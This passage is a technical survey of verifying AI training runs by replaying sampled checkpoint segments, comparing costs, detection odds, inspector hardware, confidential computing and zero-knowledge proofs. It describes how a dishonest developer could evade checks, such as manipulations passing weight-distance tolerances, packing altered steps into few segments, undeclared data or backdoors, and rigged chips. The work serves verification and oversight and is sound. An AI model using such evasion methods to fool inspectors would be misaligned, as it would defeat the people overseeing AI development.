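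They then tried manipulations designed to change particular outputs of the model while staying within the tolerance. For comparison, they ran the same test against a simple check on the distance between the weights, whose tolerance was the largest distance between honest replays. The table shows the share of manipulations that got past the simple check and changed the output as intended:

| Steps per segment | Qwen3-4B | BERT (text classifier) | ResNet-152 (image classifier) |
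|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 60% |
| 10 | 5% | 4% | 100% |
| 100 | 13% | 5% | 100% |
| 400 | 31% | 11% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 11% | 100% |

No attempt succeeded against the gradient check at any length in the table. So the segment length an inspector can safely use depends a lot on how they compare the results. Even 100-step segments seem risky with a simple distance check, while 550 steps may be fine with the gradient check.

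That conclusion needs some caution because the researchers were testing their own system, with 100 manipulations for each model, and others might find more effective ones. The tests also didn't include optimizers with running averages, which large training runs use.

False alarms could be a problem too. When the researchers calibrated the limits on a set of maths problems and then checked honest training on general instructions, 1.1% of the honest segments failed. At that rate, an honest developer would have a 27% chance of failing at least once in 29 independent draws. Calibrating on the same kind of data as the declared run would presumably avoid most of these false alarms.

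### Fixing the number of draws or the share replayed

In the cost table for *OVIG*, longer segments always look better because the committee replays 5% of the steps whatever the segment length. The amount of replay therefore stays the same, while the time spent on hashing and loading falls as segments get longer.

The number of draws also falls, however, and with it the chance of drawing a made-up segment. The effect is clearest when the committee audits only 1% of the steps:

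| Steps per segment | Draws | Chance of catching a run that is 10% made up | Total cost (unverified training = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | almost 100% | 8.2 |
| 100 | 100 | almost 100% | 1.100 |
| 500 | 20 | 88% | 1.042 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 65% | 1.035 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 41% | 1.031 |

Going from 500 steps to 2,000 saves about 1% of the training compute but more than halves the chance of catching the cheat. A reader who saw only the percentages might miss this and think the 1.031 was the better choice. With 5% audited, segments of 2,000 steps still leave 25 draws and a 93% chance of catching the cheat. The researchers recommend auditing 5% or 10% at that length, so their settings are reasonable.

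*OVIG* chooses the longest segment for which false alarms and surviving manipulations both stay below chosen limits, and lets the audited share depend on how large a deposit the company will accept. Neither the choice of length nor the size of the deposit takes the number of draws into account. At 1% audited, the deposit is about $2,436 whether the committee draws 20 segments or five. The calculation seems to set the chance of detection equal to the audited share, which is right when only one segment is bad but much too low when the company has fabricated a tenth of the run.

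The best segment length is very different if the number of draws is held at 25. The paper's timings imply that hashing a checkpoint takes about 0.6 seconds, roughly twice as long as replaying a step. The square-root rule applies again, with hashing in place of storage, and overhead is lowest with segments of about 280 steps. The overhead would then be about 4.2% instead of 14.3%, with the same chance of catching a company that fabricated 10% of the run.

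Replaying a fixed share of the steps makes more sense when the inspector is worried about a single altered step, since the chance of catching it equals the share replayed. In the illustrative run, 29 draws cover 2.9% of the steps if the segments are 1,000 steps long, 1.6% if they are 550 and 0.35% if they are 120. Part of the saving from shorter segments therefore comes from replaying fewer steps, which lowers the chance of catching a one-off change.

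If a government insisted on both making 29 draws and replaying 2.9% of the steps, the starting plan of 1,000-step segments would be the cheapest way to do it. But the extra $1 million seems hard to justify, because a developer that isn't deterred by a 1.6% chance of getting caught probably won't be deterred by a 2.9% chance either.

Cheating that affects more than one step falls in between, and the chance of catching it depends heavily on how the developer spreads it out. Suppose the developer alters 1,000 of the million steps. If the altered steps are scattered at random, about 42% of the 550-step segments will contain at least one, and 29 draws will almost certainly include some of those segments. The inspector still has to notice the difference in the replay, which may be hard if only one step in 550 is wrong. If the altered steps are consecutive, they touch only two or three segments,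 and the inspector has roughly a 4% chance of drawing one. *Trusting What You Cannot See* points out that a cheat who knows how the inspector divides up the run will pack the changes into as few segments as possible.

### Replaying only some of the layers

An inspector can also divide the model into groups of layers. Each layer passes its results (activations) to the next, and during the backward pass, gradients travel in the opposite direction. To replay only layers 5 to 8, the inspector needs the weights of those layers, the activations from layer 4 and the gradients from layer 9.

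*Trusting What You Cannot See* applies this to companies that fine-tune models for customers. The company can't show the customer its weights, so the check happens inside a secure area of an ordinary processor. That area has too little memory for a large model, so the company records the weights and optimizer state at the start and end of each group of steps, and the activations and gradients at the edges of each group of layers. The customer picks random blocks, each covering one group of layers over one group of steps, and the secure area replays them.

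For Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, training on 2,048 examples took 63 seconds without any records. With records, the results were:

| Size of each block | Training slowdown | Storage | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers × 4 steps | 36% | 201 GB | 21 seconds |
| 4 layers × 8 steps | 21% | 146 GB | 48 seconds |
| 4 layers × 16 steps | 18% | 131 GB | 76 seconds |

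Checking a single block of the largest size took longer than training the whole model on all 2,048 examples, because the secure processor is much slower than a GPU. The customer can check several blocks at once on different processors, but checking even a sample still takes a lot of processor time.

Reproduction errors also grew with the number of layers and steps in a block. In these tests, the errors stayed far smaller than the weight changes it took to plant a backdoor.

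Smaller blocks can make a check more likely to catch tampering for the same amount of replay. Suppose the company tampers with a fifth of the model's parameters at a single step. According to the paper's calculations, a customer who checks 30% of the blocks has a 51% chance of catching this if each block has four layers, and a 76% chance if each has two. When blocks are smaller, the tampering affects a greater number of them, so a random sample is more likely to include one.

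The customer can further improve the chance of detection by choosing which layers to check. If the company trains on the wrong data, the mismatch with the declared data shows up only in the first layers, because the later ones correctly process whatever reaches them. When a tenth of the data was wrong, checking 20% of all blocks at random had a 36% chance of catching it, while checking half as many blocks, all at the input, had a 98% chance.

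The problem for a large run is storing the log. Keeping checkpoints further apart doesn't shrink it, because every step produces new activations and gradients. Each layer of the illustrative model, which has a trillion parameters, might plausibly pass on 25,600 numbers per token. At 16 bits each, the activations and gradients at one boundary between layers would then take up about 100 KB per token. For 20 trillion tokens, that's around 2,000 PB, or 170 times as much as all 1,000 checkpoints in the starting plan. Storing it for six months at $20 per TB-month would cost about $246 million, which is more than the run itself. A useful division of the model would need many such boundaries.

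A developer could avoid most of this by recording activations only after the draw. It would replay the drawn segment itself, commit to the activations and gradients from that replay, and let the inspector pick a few blocks to check. One step of the illustrative run would produce a manageable 2 TB or so per boundary. The inspector would also need far less memory. If the model had 128 layers, the weights and optimizer state for four of them would take 375 GB, compared with 12 TB for the whole model, and could fit on a single server with eight AI chips. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement on a large model.

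Replaying layers during training avoids the log. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that does this to find faulty chips. In a large run, many groups of chips hold copies of the same layers and normally process different data. From time to time, SCOUT gives several of these groups the same input, compares short signatures of their results and flags any chip whose signature differs from the majority. It can't catch a dishonest developer, who controls all the copies and could make their results match. But it could help an honest developer find a chip that makes silent arithmetic errors before those errors reach a checkpoint and make it impossible for an inspector to reproduce.

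## The inspector's hardware and time

Replaying 29 segments of the illustrative run takes about 2.4 million chip-hours, whether the inspector uses a thousand chips or as many as the developer's 34,700. The number of chips determines how long the replay takes. It also affects the cost, because an inspector with its own cluster also pays for the chips between inspections.

### From chip-hours to days

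A short formula gives the waiting time:

days of replay = replayed fraction × days of training ÷ relative size of the cluster

An inspector with 1,024 chips has about 3% as many as the developer. The 29 segments make up 2.9% of the run, so replaying them on those chips takes about as long as the original training did.

| Inspector's chips | Relative size | One 1,000-step segment | 29 of them | 29 segments of 550 steps |
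|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.7% | 13.6 days | 393 days | 215 days |
| 1,024 | 3% | 3.4 days | 98 days | 54 days |
| 4,096 | 12% | 20 hours | 25 days | 13 days |
| 34,700 | 100% | 2.4 hours | 2.9 days | 1.6 days |

The last column uses the segment length that gave the lowest combined cost of replay and storage.

The inspector can replay several segments at once, because each has its own starting checkpoint, but the steps within a segment have to run in order. Four groups of 1,024 chips could each replay a segment in 3.4 days. They would need eight rounds for 29 segments, with three groups idle in the last, so the job would take 27 days instead of 25. The smaller groups might make up the difference by needing less communication between machines.

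Hardware will fail during replays this long. At the failure rate in Meta's Llama 3 training, 1,024 chips would have a failure every two days, and about 80% of the 1,000-step segments would have at least one. The inspector would need to save the state of the replay every hour or two to avoid restarting segments from the beginning.

### The smallest workable cluster

The cluster's memory has to hold everything a training step uses. For the illustrative model, the 32-bit weights and the optimizer's averages take 12 TB, a 16-bit working copy of the weights takes 2 TB, and the gradients take 4 TB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so holding all 18 TB takes 225 chips.

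Training also needs memory for activations, because the backward pass uses them again. With 256 chips, about 2.5 TB is left for these. The program can save memory by keeping only each layer's output and recomputing the other activations when it needs them. If the model has 128 layers that each output 25,600 numbers per token, 2.5 TB is then enough for a few dozen texts of 8,000 tokens at a time. Recomputing makes the replay take up to a third more arithmetic than the original training, unless the developer trained this way too.

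About 256 chips would have enough memory to run the replay, but they would take more than a year. A cluster large enough to finish in a reasonable time will usually have plenty of memory.

A cluster of 1,024 chips can still reproduce what 34,700 did. Suppose the developer used 34 groups of about 1,020 chips, each with a full copy of the model and its own share of every batch. The inspector's cluster can take the place of each group in turn:

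1. It processes the first group's share of the batch, in the same small pieces and the same order as the developer did, and saves the gradient.
2. It does the same for the other 33 shares, without changing the weights.
3. It adds the 34 gradients in the order that the developer's network added them.
4. It updates the weights and starts the next step.

This takes 34 times as long as the original, which is how 2.4 hours becomes 3.4 days.

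The third step can require extra memory. If the developer's software added the gradients in order from group 1 to group 34, the inspector needs only a running total. But many clusters pass partial sums around a ring of groups, and different parts of the gradient start at different places in the ring. For a part that starts at group 20, the inspector has to keep the gradients from groups 1 to 19 until it has added those from groups 20 to 34. Across all the parts, it would have to store about half of the gradients, or 66 TB. That is roughly half a terabyte per eight-chip server, which fits in ordinary server memory.

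Donaghy and colleagues' audit program works similarly, but nobody seems to have published a test with a model that fills hundreds of chips.

### When the chips or the layout differ

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) tested which changes alter the results when a trained language model processes text. Training also includes a backward pass, so these tests cover only part of what an inspector would replay.

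Two chips of the same type gave identical results even when they belonged to different cloud companies. Spreading a model's layers over one, two or four chips didn't change the output either, because the chips only pass finished results to each other. Splitting a single matrix across chips can change the output, because each chip then computes only part of a sum. An inspector can therefore put more or fewer layers on each chip than the developer did, but should split the matrices the same way.

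As in reinforcement learning, the results often changed with the number of texts the chip processed together, but never with the content of the other texts. Major updates to the software libraries changed the model's intermediate results by 1% to 5%. The inspector therefore needs the developer's exact software versions and has to test the replay again whenever the developer updates them.

Replaying the run on a different type of chip is harder, because part of the order of addition is built into the hardware. The A100, for instance, adds eight products at a time when it multiplies matrices, and software can't change that. An inspector with another type of chip has to accept results that match only within a tolerance, or ask the developer to train with much slower software.

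The inspector could also emulate the AI chips in software. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts every bit of a 4-billion-parameter model's results on four types of NVIDIA chip. To get one operation exactly right, it looks up the answer in a 4 GB table of everything the chip can produce. But an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that emulating AI chips costs around 10,000 times as much as using them. At that rate, emulating one step of the illustrative run would cost as much as 833,000 chip-hours, or 1% of the run. Emulation seems useful for settling a dispute about one operation, but not for replaying segments.

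### Costs that chip-hours leave out

An inspector that keeps chips year-round pays for them even when they are idle. At $2 per chip-hour, 1,024 chips cost about $18 million a year. One inspection with 1,000-step segments occupies them for 98 days. If that is the year's only inspection, it costs 11% of the illustrative run's cost, compared with 2.9% if the inspector paid only for those 98 days. Three inspections a year would cost about $6 million each, or 3.6%. A cluster of 4,096 chips would be faster but would cost $72 million a year, or 43% of the run's cost.

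Buying the chips might be cheaper than renting them. At the $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues use, 1,024 chips cost about $31 million, excluding servers, networking and electricity. Between replays, the inspector could also use the cluster for other confidential work, such as the safety tests that Baker and colleagues suggest running on such machines.

**Moving data in.** If the site has no network connection, someone has to carry in the 16 hard drives of checkpoints. At around 250 MB per second per drive, copying them all takes about a day and a half. The inspector can copy one segment first and replay it while copying the others, so the chips sit idle only briefly. If the developer insists on destroying the drives afterwards, that adds about $19,500 at August 2026 prices.

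**Porting.** An inspector that doesn't trust the developer's type of chip could ask for a version of the training program that runs on the inspector's own chips. Baker and colleagues suggest this as a check on chips that might have been secretly sabotaged. Ten engineers working for six months, at $500,000 a year each, would cost $2.5 million, or 1.5% of the cost of the run. These are guesses, and the cost could be higher for a developer with a lot of specialised software. If both sides use the same chips and software, there should be little to port.

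The newsletter writer elsiejang1 notes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Anthropic trains and runs its models on Amazon, Google and NVIDIA chips. An inspector that wanted exact results from all three would need three clusters, and each would be idle for more of the year than a single cluster would. It would also need to keep old chips for as long as it might have to replay old runs. Baker and colleagues suggest copying only individual pods (small blocks of connected machines) to save money, but a small copy takes longer to replay a segment.

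**Security.** In Baker and colleagues' outline, the developer's side controls an outer room around the cluster, blocks stray wires and radio signals, supervises the operators and checks that nobody leaves with a storage device. Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes about five people. If the site has four posts and each person costs $150,000 a year (also guesses), security costs $3 million a year, or about $820,000 for 100 days.

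### Whose chips to use

Replaying on the developer's own chips would avoid most of these costs, because the chips would go back to other work afterwards, the software already runs on them and the records would stay in the building. The 29 segments would occupy the full cluster for 2.9 days, or 1,024 of its chips for 98 days, and the replay would cost $4.8 million either way.

However, the developer could rig its chips to return the recorded result without doing the computation. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a way to use chips that the inspector doesn't trust. A small, simple computer that the inspector does trust sends the chips the inputs but not the recorded result, then compares their answer with that result. Chips that don't have the recorded result can match it only by doing the computation.

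For training segments, the inspector would have to make sure that the chips don't already have the answer, which is the recorded weights. The weights for all 1,000 segments take up 4,000 TB, or 31 TB for each of the 128 servers in a 1,024-chip cluster. Ordinary server drives could hold that much, so the inspector would have to remove or wipe them. Cankaya estimates that wiping and checking a pod's working memory takes tens of minutes, while drives take hours. The inspector would also need to cut the chips off from the rest of the building so that nobody could send them the answer after the draw.

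If the sample includes two neighbouring segments, the inspector should replay the earlier one first. The earlier segment ends at the checkpoint where the later one starts, so replaying the later one first would give the chips the earlier segment's result before they replay it. With 29 draws from 1,000 segments, the sample is more likely than not to include at least one such pair.

Confidential computing relies on security features inside the chip instead of guards and isolation. The chip keeps the data encrypted and signs a statement of which program it ran. This could let the inspector rent chips for a few weeks and pay nothing between inspections. The UK AI Security Institute has used the technology in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, but for confidential safety tests rather than for replaying training.

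*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes this approach as fast but dependent on trust in the hardware maker. That dependence may be acceptable when a government inspects companies in its own country, but probably not between the United States and China. Baker and colleagues also report that in 2024 alone, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of these and related features.

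The feature may also not work at the scale needed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that it works only on single AI chips so far, whereas the illustrative model needs at least 225 working together. This limit may already be out of date, because the paper's source for it is older and NVIDIA had said that its next generation would support several chips.

For rival governments, a guarded cluster of the same type of chip the developer used seems the safest of these options. Using the developer's own chips would be cheaper, and would become more attractive if someone showed that the isolation and wiping work on a large cluster.

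### Inspecting while the run is still going

An inspector that waits until training ends and then uses 1,024 chips reaches a verdict 54 to 98 days later. That may be soon enough for a fine or a diplomatic protest. Shavit, for instance, aims to find violations from "the past few months". But Shavit also points out that once a forbidden model exists, people can copy its weights undetected and run it on consumer hardware. If an agreement bans the release of a model until it passes inspection, the developer also has to wait that long, which could cost it far more than the replay.

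Rolling inspection shortens the delay by starting during training. The developer submits a commitment after each segment, and the inspector immediately decides at random whether to replay that segment. With 550-step segments and a 1.6% chance of selection, the inspector would select about 29 segments over the run. Replaying each one takes 1.9 days on 1,024 chips.

The cluster would then be busy 54% of the time. The free time is useful because random draws sometimes come close together. According to a standard queueing formula, a drawn segment would wait about a day on average before its replay starts, so the result would come about three days after the draw. With 1,000-step segments, the same cluster would be busy 98% of the time, and a few extra draws could cause a queue lasting weeks.

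The inspector would also catch some cheating much earlier. If a developer faked 10% of the segments, spread evenly over the run, the inspector would have a 50% chance of catching it within about four weeks of the start. If the cheating began in the last week, the inspector would still catch it only after training had ended, if at all.

Keeping 1,024 chips for the 100 days costs $4.9 million. Of this, $2.6 million pays for the replay and $2.3 million for idle time, assuming that other inspections use the chips for the rest of the year. Adding security brings the costs beyond the replay to about $3.1 million, or 1.9% of the cost of the run.

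Rolling inspection also lets the inspector use the same chips and software as the developer while both are current, so there is less need to keep old ones. But the trusted cluster has to be ready before training starts. The inspector can still make further checks later, for as long as the developer keeps the records.

### Proposed sizes and budgets

Cankaya gives the most specific proposal for the size of a trusted site. The site would have three small clusters inside the developer's data centre, one trusted by the developer, one by the inspector and one by a third party. All three would receive the same inputs, and no result would leave until their outputs agreed. The site might fit in three server racks. The verification system should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. It should take weeks or months to deploy.

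Three racks may be enough to check samples of a finished model's work, which is Cankaya's main concern, but they look too small to replay segments of the illustrative run. A common type of NVIDIA rack holds 72 chips. Even if each chip were 2.5 times as fast as an H100, one rack would need 19 days to replay a 1,000-step segment and about a year and a half to replay 29 segments. Having all three racks replay every segment would also triple the replay compute, to 8.7% of the run's compute.

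Rodriguez and Cox summarise Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China. They estimate that the initial verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that each new data centre would cost perhaps 0.1% to 1% more. These figures cover every kind of verification, not just replay.

About 347 chips would make up 1% of the illustrative cluster. They would need 290 days to replay 29 segments of 1,000 steps, but only 35 days to replay the same number of segments of about 120 steps, the best length when checkpoints are in cheap archive storage. So 1% could be enough if the segments are short. At 0.1%, the inspector would have 35 chips, too few to hold the model and its optimizer state in their own memory.

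No one seems to have published a budget or timetable for a cluster built to replay training, or to have piloted one. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in 2024 grants for research on a related idea, secure devices that monitor AI chips from the outside. The same amount would pay for 1,024 chips for about 12 weeks. Scher and Thiergart list mutually trusted data centres among the technologies that need an early start, because most of the verification methods they studied still require years of research.

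## What published estimates say about frontier-scale runs

Nobody seems to have published a measured figure for what sampled replay would add to the cost of a frontier-scale run. Researchers have measured the overhead on much smaller models, but for large runs they have calculated parts of it or given a general judgement. Most of the figures leave something out, so a lower percentage doesn't necessarily mean a cheaper check.

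### Judgements without a percentage

Shavit compares a 1% overhead with a 20% overhead. The 1% is a benchmark for what developers might accept, not an estimate, because Shavit didn't calculate the overhead of pausing, storage and replay. Shavit argues that the history of arms control suggests very strict verification can make countries less likely to comply, so a less thorough check with lower overhead may achieve more.

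Shavit calculated numbers only for inspecting chips. Each chip saves a copy of the weights in its memory at random moments, about once every ten days. Inspectors later visit a sample of the chips and check that the developer's records account for the saved copies. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses some of them for a run about the size of the illustrative one. Inspectors would have to check about 60 chips a year to have a 90% chance of detecting that run.

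Saving these copies also takes time. The illustrative cluster of 34,700 chips would save about 3,470 copies a day, or one every 25 seconds, and a chip frozen while its copy is saved can hold up all the others. The run would slow by 0.4% if each freeze lasted a tenth of a second, and by 4% if it lasted a full second. Chips could save copies a tenth as often, but inspectors would then have to check about 200 chips a year instead of 60. Replay works without these copies, so the slowdown arises only if the inspector also wants to tie the records to particular chips.

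Scher and Thiergart expect replay to need "much less compute" than the original run, but they don't give a percentage. They think developers could start keeping the necessary records within a year, while replay would take one to five years to develop. They also say a government could accept 20% slower training in order to disguise it as ordinary use of a model. An overhead of 20% might therefore deter an honest company but not a government that wanted to cheat.

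Their judgement leaves out the cost of showing that the developer had no chip time left for a second run. Chips often repeat some operations during training to save memory, so a run that needs 10²⁵ operations might use 1.5 × 10²⁵. A developer could falsely claim to have repeated operations and spend the spare chip time on something else. An inspector with the same chips and software could get some evidence at no extra cost by timing the replayed steps and comparing the times with the declared chip-hours.

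### The arithmetic on storage

Baker and colleagues judge that storing data for verification adds little cost or delay. However, the calculation in their appendix covers the data that people send to a finished model, not the checkpoints of a training run.

One published estimate of storage cost is based on a 2 TB solid-state drive that costs $90 and lasts a year. Storing one byte on it for a month costs 3.75 × 10⁻¹² dollars. Processing that byte with a 70-billion-parameter model, on an H100 at $2 an hour, costs 1.96 × 10⁻⁸ dollars, or about 5,000 times as much. Storage therefore adds about 0.02% to the processing cost, which the paper describes as on the order of 0.01%.

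The calculation is cautious in assuming that the H100 always runs at full speed, which lowers the estimated cost of processing and so raises storage's share. The percentage is still tiny because text takes up little space compared with the computing it needs, but checkpoints take up far more. The illustrative run has 80 TB of training data and 12,000 TB of checkpoints. At Baker and colleagues' disk price, six months of storage would cost about $1,800 for the data (0.001% of the run's cost) and $270,000 for the checkpoints (0.16%).

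Their disk price works out at $45 per TB, which is still realistic for hard drives but far below the 2026 price of solid-state drives. It also leaves out servers, electricity, staff and spare copies. The big cloud companies' rate presumably includes these, so the 0.9% figure for checkpoints based on that rate seems a better guide to the full cost.

### Testing every segment without replaying it

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud calculated in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) that an inspector could run some simple tests on every segment for 1.3% of the original run's compute. Baker and colleagues draw on these tests for the low-compute checks they want to run alongside replay.

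The main test works because a model is slightly better at predicting text it has just trained on. The inspector runs each checkpoint on 1% of the data from the segment before it and compares the model's errors with its errors on similar text the developer held back from training. The model's advantage on the training data should be greatest at that checkpoint and then fade. If there is no advantage, the developer probably didn't train on the declared data.

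The 1.3% seems to come from four sets of predictions per segment. Two are for a sample of the segment's data, before and after training on it. The other two are for held-back text and for a sample of data from the whole run. Each set covers as much text as 1% of the segment. Choi and colleagues assume that running a model takes a third as much compute as training it on the same text, so the four sets take 4/3 of 1%, or about 1.3%, of the compute used to train on the segment.

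This figure excludes replay. For their main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000, which divided the run into only 18 segments. Replaying one segment would take 5.6% of the original compute, more than four times as much as all the tests combined.

The researchers tried several kinds of cheating:

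- **Joining two runs.** The weights jumped at the join, and the model showed no sign of having learned from the data before it. The researchers also tried hiding a jump with made-up checkpoints, each a weighted average of two real ones. These failed the memory test.
- **Skipping data.** The inspector can estimate the largest share that the developer could have skipped. Take the improvement that only the worst 10% of held-back examples fall below. If the developer skipped the whole segment, about 10% of its data should fall below that mark too. If only 5% does, the developer skipped at most about half. In tests with 5%, 50% and 95% of the data missing, the method reliably told these segments from honest ones.
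- **Adding undeclared data.** The memory test missed this, because an inspector can't test a model on text that they don't know about. But adding 50% more text, or 5% of computer code, made the weights move unusually far, and replaying the segment exposed the difference.

A modest amount of undeclared data in a few segments would still go undetected, as would a backdoor that needed only a few examples. Tests that depend on a random data order don't work for reinforcement learning.

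When the tests can detect the cheating, they greatly reduce the amount of replay needed. An inspector who picks segments at random has to replay 95% of the run to have a 95% chance of finding a single false segment. Testing every segment and replaying the suspicious one would take about 1.4% of the run's computation, plus another 0.1% for each honest segment that looked suspicious by accident.

Baker and colleagues list other tests, such as checking whether the model improves with compute at the usual rate and whether the gradients from different batches are suspiciously alike. They don't know which combination an inspector would need to rule out forged records, and nobody seems to have priced a full set.

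### How the cost grows with the size of the run

Choi and colleagues say only that the compute needed for checking grows no faster than the compute used for the run. They don't extrapolate their 1.3% figure to a particular large model. If the inspector always tests 1% of the data, the share stays at 1.3%. For the illustrative run, that is about 1.1 million chip-hours, or 44 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips.

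However, a bigger run may not need a bigger sample. In the GPT-2 experiment, 1% of a segment was about 4.9 million tokens. If that many tokens were enough for each segment of the illustrative run, the tests would take about 27,000 chip-hours, or 0.03% of the run.

It's hard to say whether it would be enough. The researchers found a stronger memory effect in larger models, but the largest they tested had 1 billion parameters. The effect also appeared weaker near the end of training, when developers usually make smaller changes to the weights. Each step of the illustrative run also averages over about 40 times as many tokens as a step of the GPT-2 run, which might leave a fainter trace of any one text.

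Testing every segment takes so little computing that moving the checkpoints could take longer than the tests themselves. The tests require the weights from all 1,000 checkpoints, or 4,000 TB, which would fill 134 hard drives, compared with 16 for 29 replays. Reading all the drives in parallel would still take about a day and a half. If the developer insisted on destroying the drives afterwards, replacing them would cost about $163,000, or 0.1% of the cost of the run.

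The preprint of *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* calls the hardware for replay an "expensive requirement" and suggests a way to manage with less of it. The developer would replay a suspicious segment on its own cluster, saving checkpoints closer together. The inspector would test these checkpoints and ask for further rounds until the suspicious segment is short enough to replay on a small cluster.

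In the illustrative run, the developer could save a checkpoint every 50 steps while replaying a 1,000-step segment. The inspector's 1,024 chips could then replay 50 steps in four hours, compared with 3.4 days for the whole segment. The developer still replays all 1,000 steps, so this doesn't reduce the total compute. The tests also have to identify the right 50 steps. If one of the 20 stretches were false, an inspector who picked one at random would have a 5% chance of finding it.

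Cankaya calculates that an inspector could check a finished model's answers by recomputing a sample of them on tens to hundreds of ordinary processors, and that this number doesn't have to grow with the developer's compute or the number of answers its chips produce.

The number of samples needed to check training doesn't depend on the size of the run either, but each sample is much larger. A single step of the illustrative run takes 83 chip-hours.

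### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could make the trusted cluster unnecessary. It would let the developer prove that it had done the declared computation without revealing the weights or data. The inspector would need very little computing power to check the proof.

Most of the computation goes into producing the proof. Arun and colleagues, who developed the Verde dispute procedure, estimate that this takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program normally. At 10,000 times, proving one step of the illustrative run would take 833,000 chip-hours, or 1% of the run's total. Proving every step would cost about $1.7 trillion.

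Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, cite an even higher estimate of about 500,000 times, which they attribute to Baker and colleagues. But they argue that a different design would add only 2% to 10% to the developer's training costs. It works like this:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and a description of every operation in a training step.
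2. During training, the software hashes several intermediate results in each layer at every step. A separate device hashes the messages that pass between machines.
3. The inspector picks a step. The developer loads the weights for that step and repeats the computation on ordinary AI chips.
4. The inspector picks random numbers from the results. The developer proves that those numbers are correct and that they match the earlier hashes.

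The design is therefore also a form of sampled replay, but the developer does the replaying and the proof replaces the trusted cluster.

Most of the saving comes from proving only a sample of each result. Multiplying two large matrices might produce 134 million numbers, of which the inspector picks 4,605. If at least 1% of the numbers are wrong, the chance of missing all the wrong ones is

0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰

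This has the same weakness as drawing 29 segments. If only one number in 10,000 is wrong, the inspector will miss it 63% of the time. The inspector will also miss any altered step they don't pick, unless it shows up in another check.

The 2% to 10% is a projection for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, with a training budget of $100 million. The tests behind it were much smaller:

| Part of the cost | Result so far | Projection |
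|---|---|---|
| Making training bitwise reproducible | 1.6–8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s | 1.6–8.2% |
| Hashing intermediate results | 1.6–3.3% | 0.5–1.5% |
| Storing the weights from the last 100 steps | no test | under 0.1% |
| Total | about 3–12% | about 2–10% |

The projection assumes that reproducible training slows a 405-billion-parameter model no more than it slowed the 7-billion-parameter one, and that hashing becomes two to three times faster. With current hashing software, the upper end of the projected range would exceed single digits.

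Reproducible training may slow runs less than this. Most of the slowdown came from the attention backward pass, where Achanta's method could largely avoid it.

Checking a frontier-scale run could also be more expensive. Developers often split individual matrices across chips when training very large models, which the 7-billion-parameter test didn't do. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that the standard settings for making the resulting traffic between chips repeatable reduce its speed by 64% to 89%. If that traffic took up a tenth of each step (a guess), the whole run would take 18% to 81% longer. The researchers propose writing special software to avoid this. An inspector who wanted exact replay could face the same problem even without using any proofs.

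The storage figure is low because it covers only the most recent 100 steps. To let the inspector pick any step from the illustrative run, the developer would have to store 2 TB of weights for each of a million steps, which would cost about $240 million for six months. The developer could instead save a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and retrain from the one before the chosen step, which would take about 42,000 chip-hours on average.

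The developer's 2% to 10% doesn't include the cost of producing the proofs, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also project, at a fraction of a percent of the training budget. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a model with even 1 million parameters, and they call this the riskiest part of the plan. They think a working prototype is about three years away. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or sparse models.

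Even if all of this works, proofs may not be cheaper than a trusted cluster. For the illustrative run, guarding a cluster of 1,024 chips and paying for its idle time during training would add about 1.9% to the cost of the run. The hashing that proofs need might add nearly as much. The stronger argument for proofs is that the weights and data would never have to leave the developer's machines.

### The figures side by side

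The table gives each overhead as a share of the run that the researchers tested or modelled, except that Baker and colleagues compared storage with the cost of running a finished model.

| Source | Model or run | What the figure covers | Overhead | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Networks of about 300,000 parameters | Replay of ten segments | 1.5–13% | Measured |
| Nguyen and colleagues | The same networks | Whole check, including a reference run | 170–230% | Measured |
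| Xia and colleagues | Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps | Replay of 34 steps, with loading | 40% | Measured, as elapsed time |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion parameters | Slower, reproducible training | About 400% | Measured |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion parameters | Fingerprints at every step | Up to 19% | Measured |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | 7 billion parameters | Slower, reproducible training | 1.6–8.2% | Measured |
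| *OVIG* | Fine-tuning 24.9 million weights for a million steps | Hashing, and replay of 5% of steps | 14% | Calculated from timings |
| Choi and colleagues | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Tests on every segment, without replay | 1.3% | Calculated |
| Baker and colleagues | A 70-billion-parameter model in use | Storing data for a month | 0.02% | Calculated |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | 405 billion parameters | Reproducible training, hashing and recent weights | 2–10% | Projected |
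| Scher and Thiergart | Any large run | Replay | "Much less" than the run | Judged |
| Shavit | Any large run | Pauses, storage and replay | No estimate | 1% and 20% are yardsticks |

Xia and colleagues' 40% is elapsed time on a shared chip, and they don't draw any conclusions about compute from it.

The replay percentages from small experiments are probably too high for a frontier run, mainly because the experiments were short. The 500 steps that Nguyen and colleagues replayed made up as much as 12% of a run, but would be only 0.05% of a million-step run. An inspector would probably replay longer segments of a large run, but the share replayed could still be much lower.

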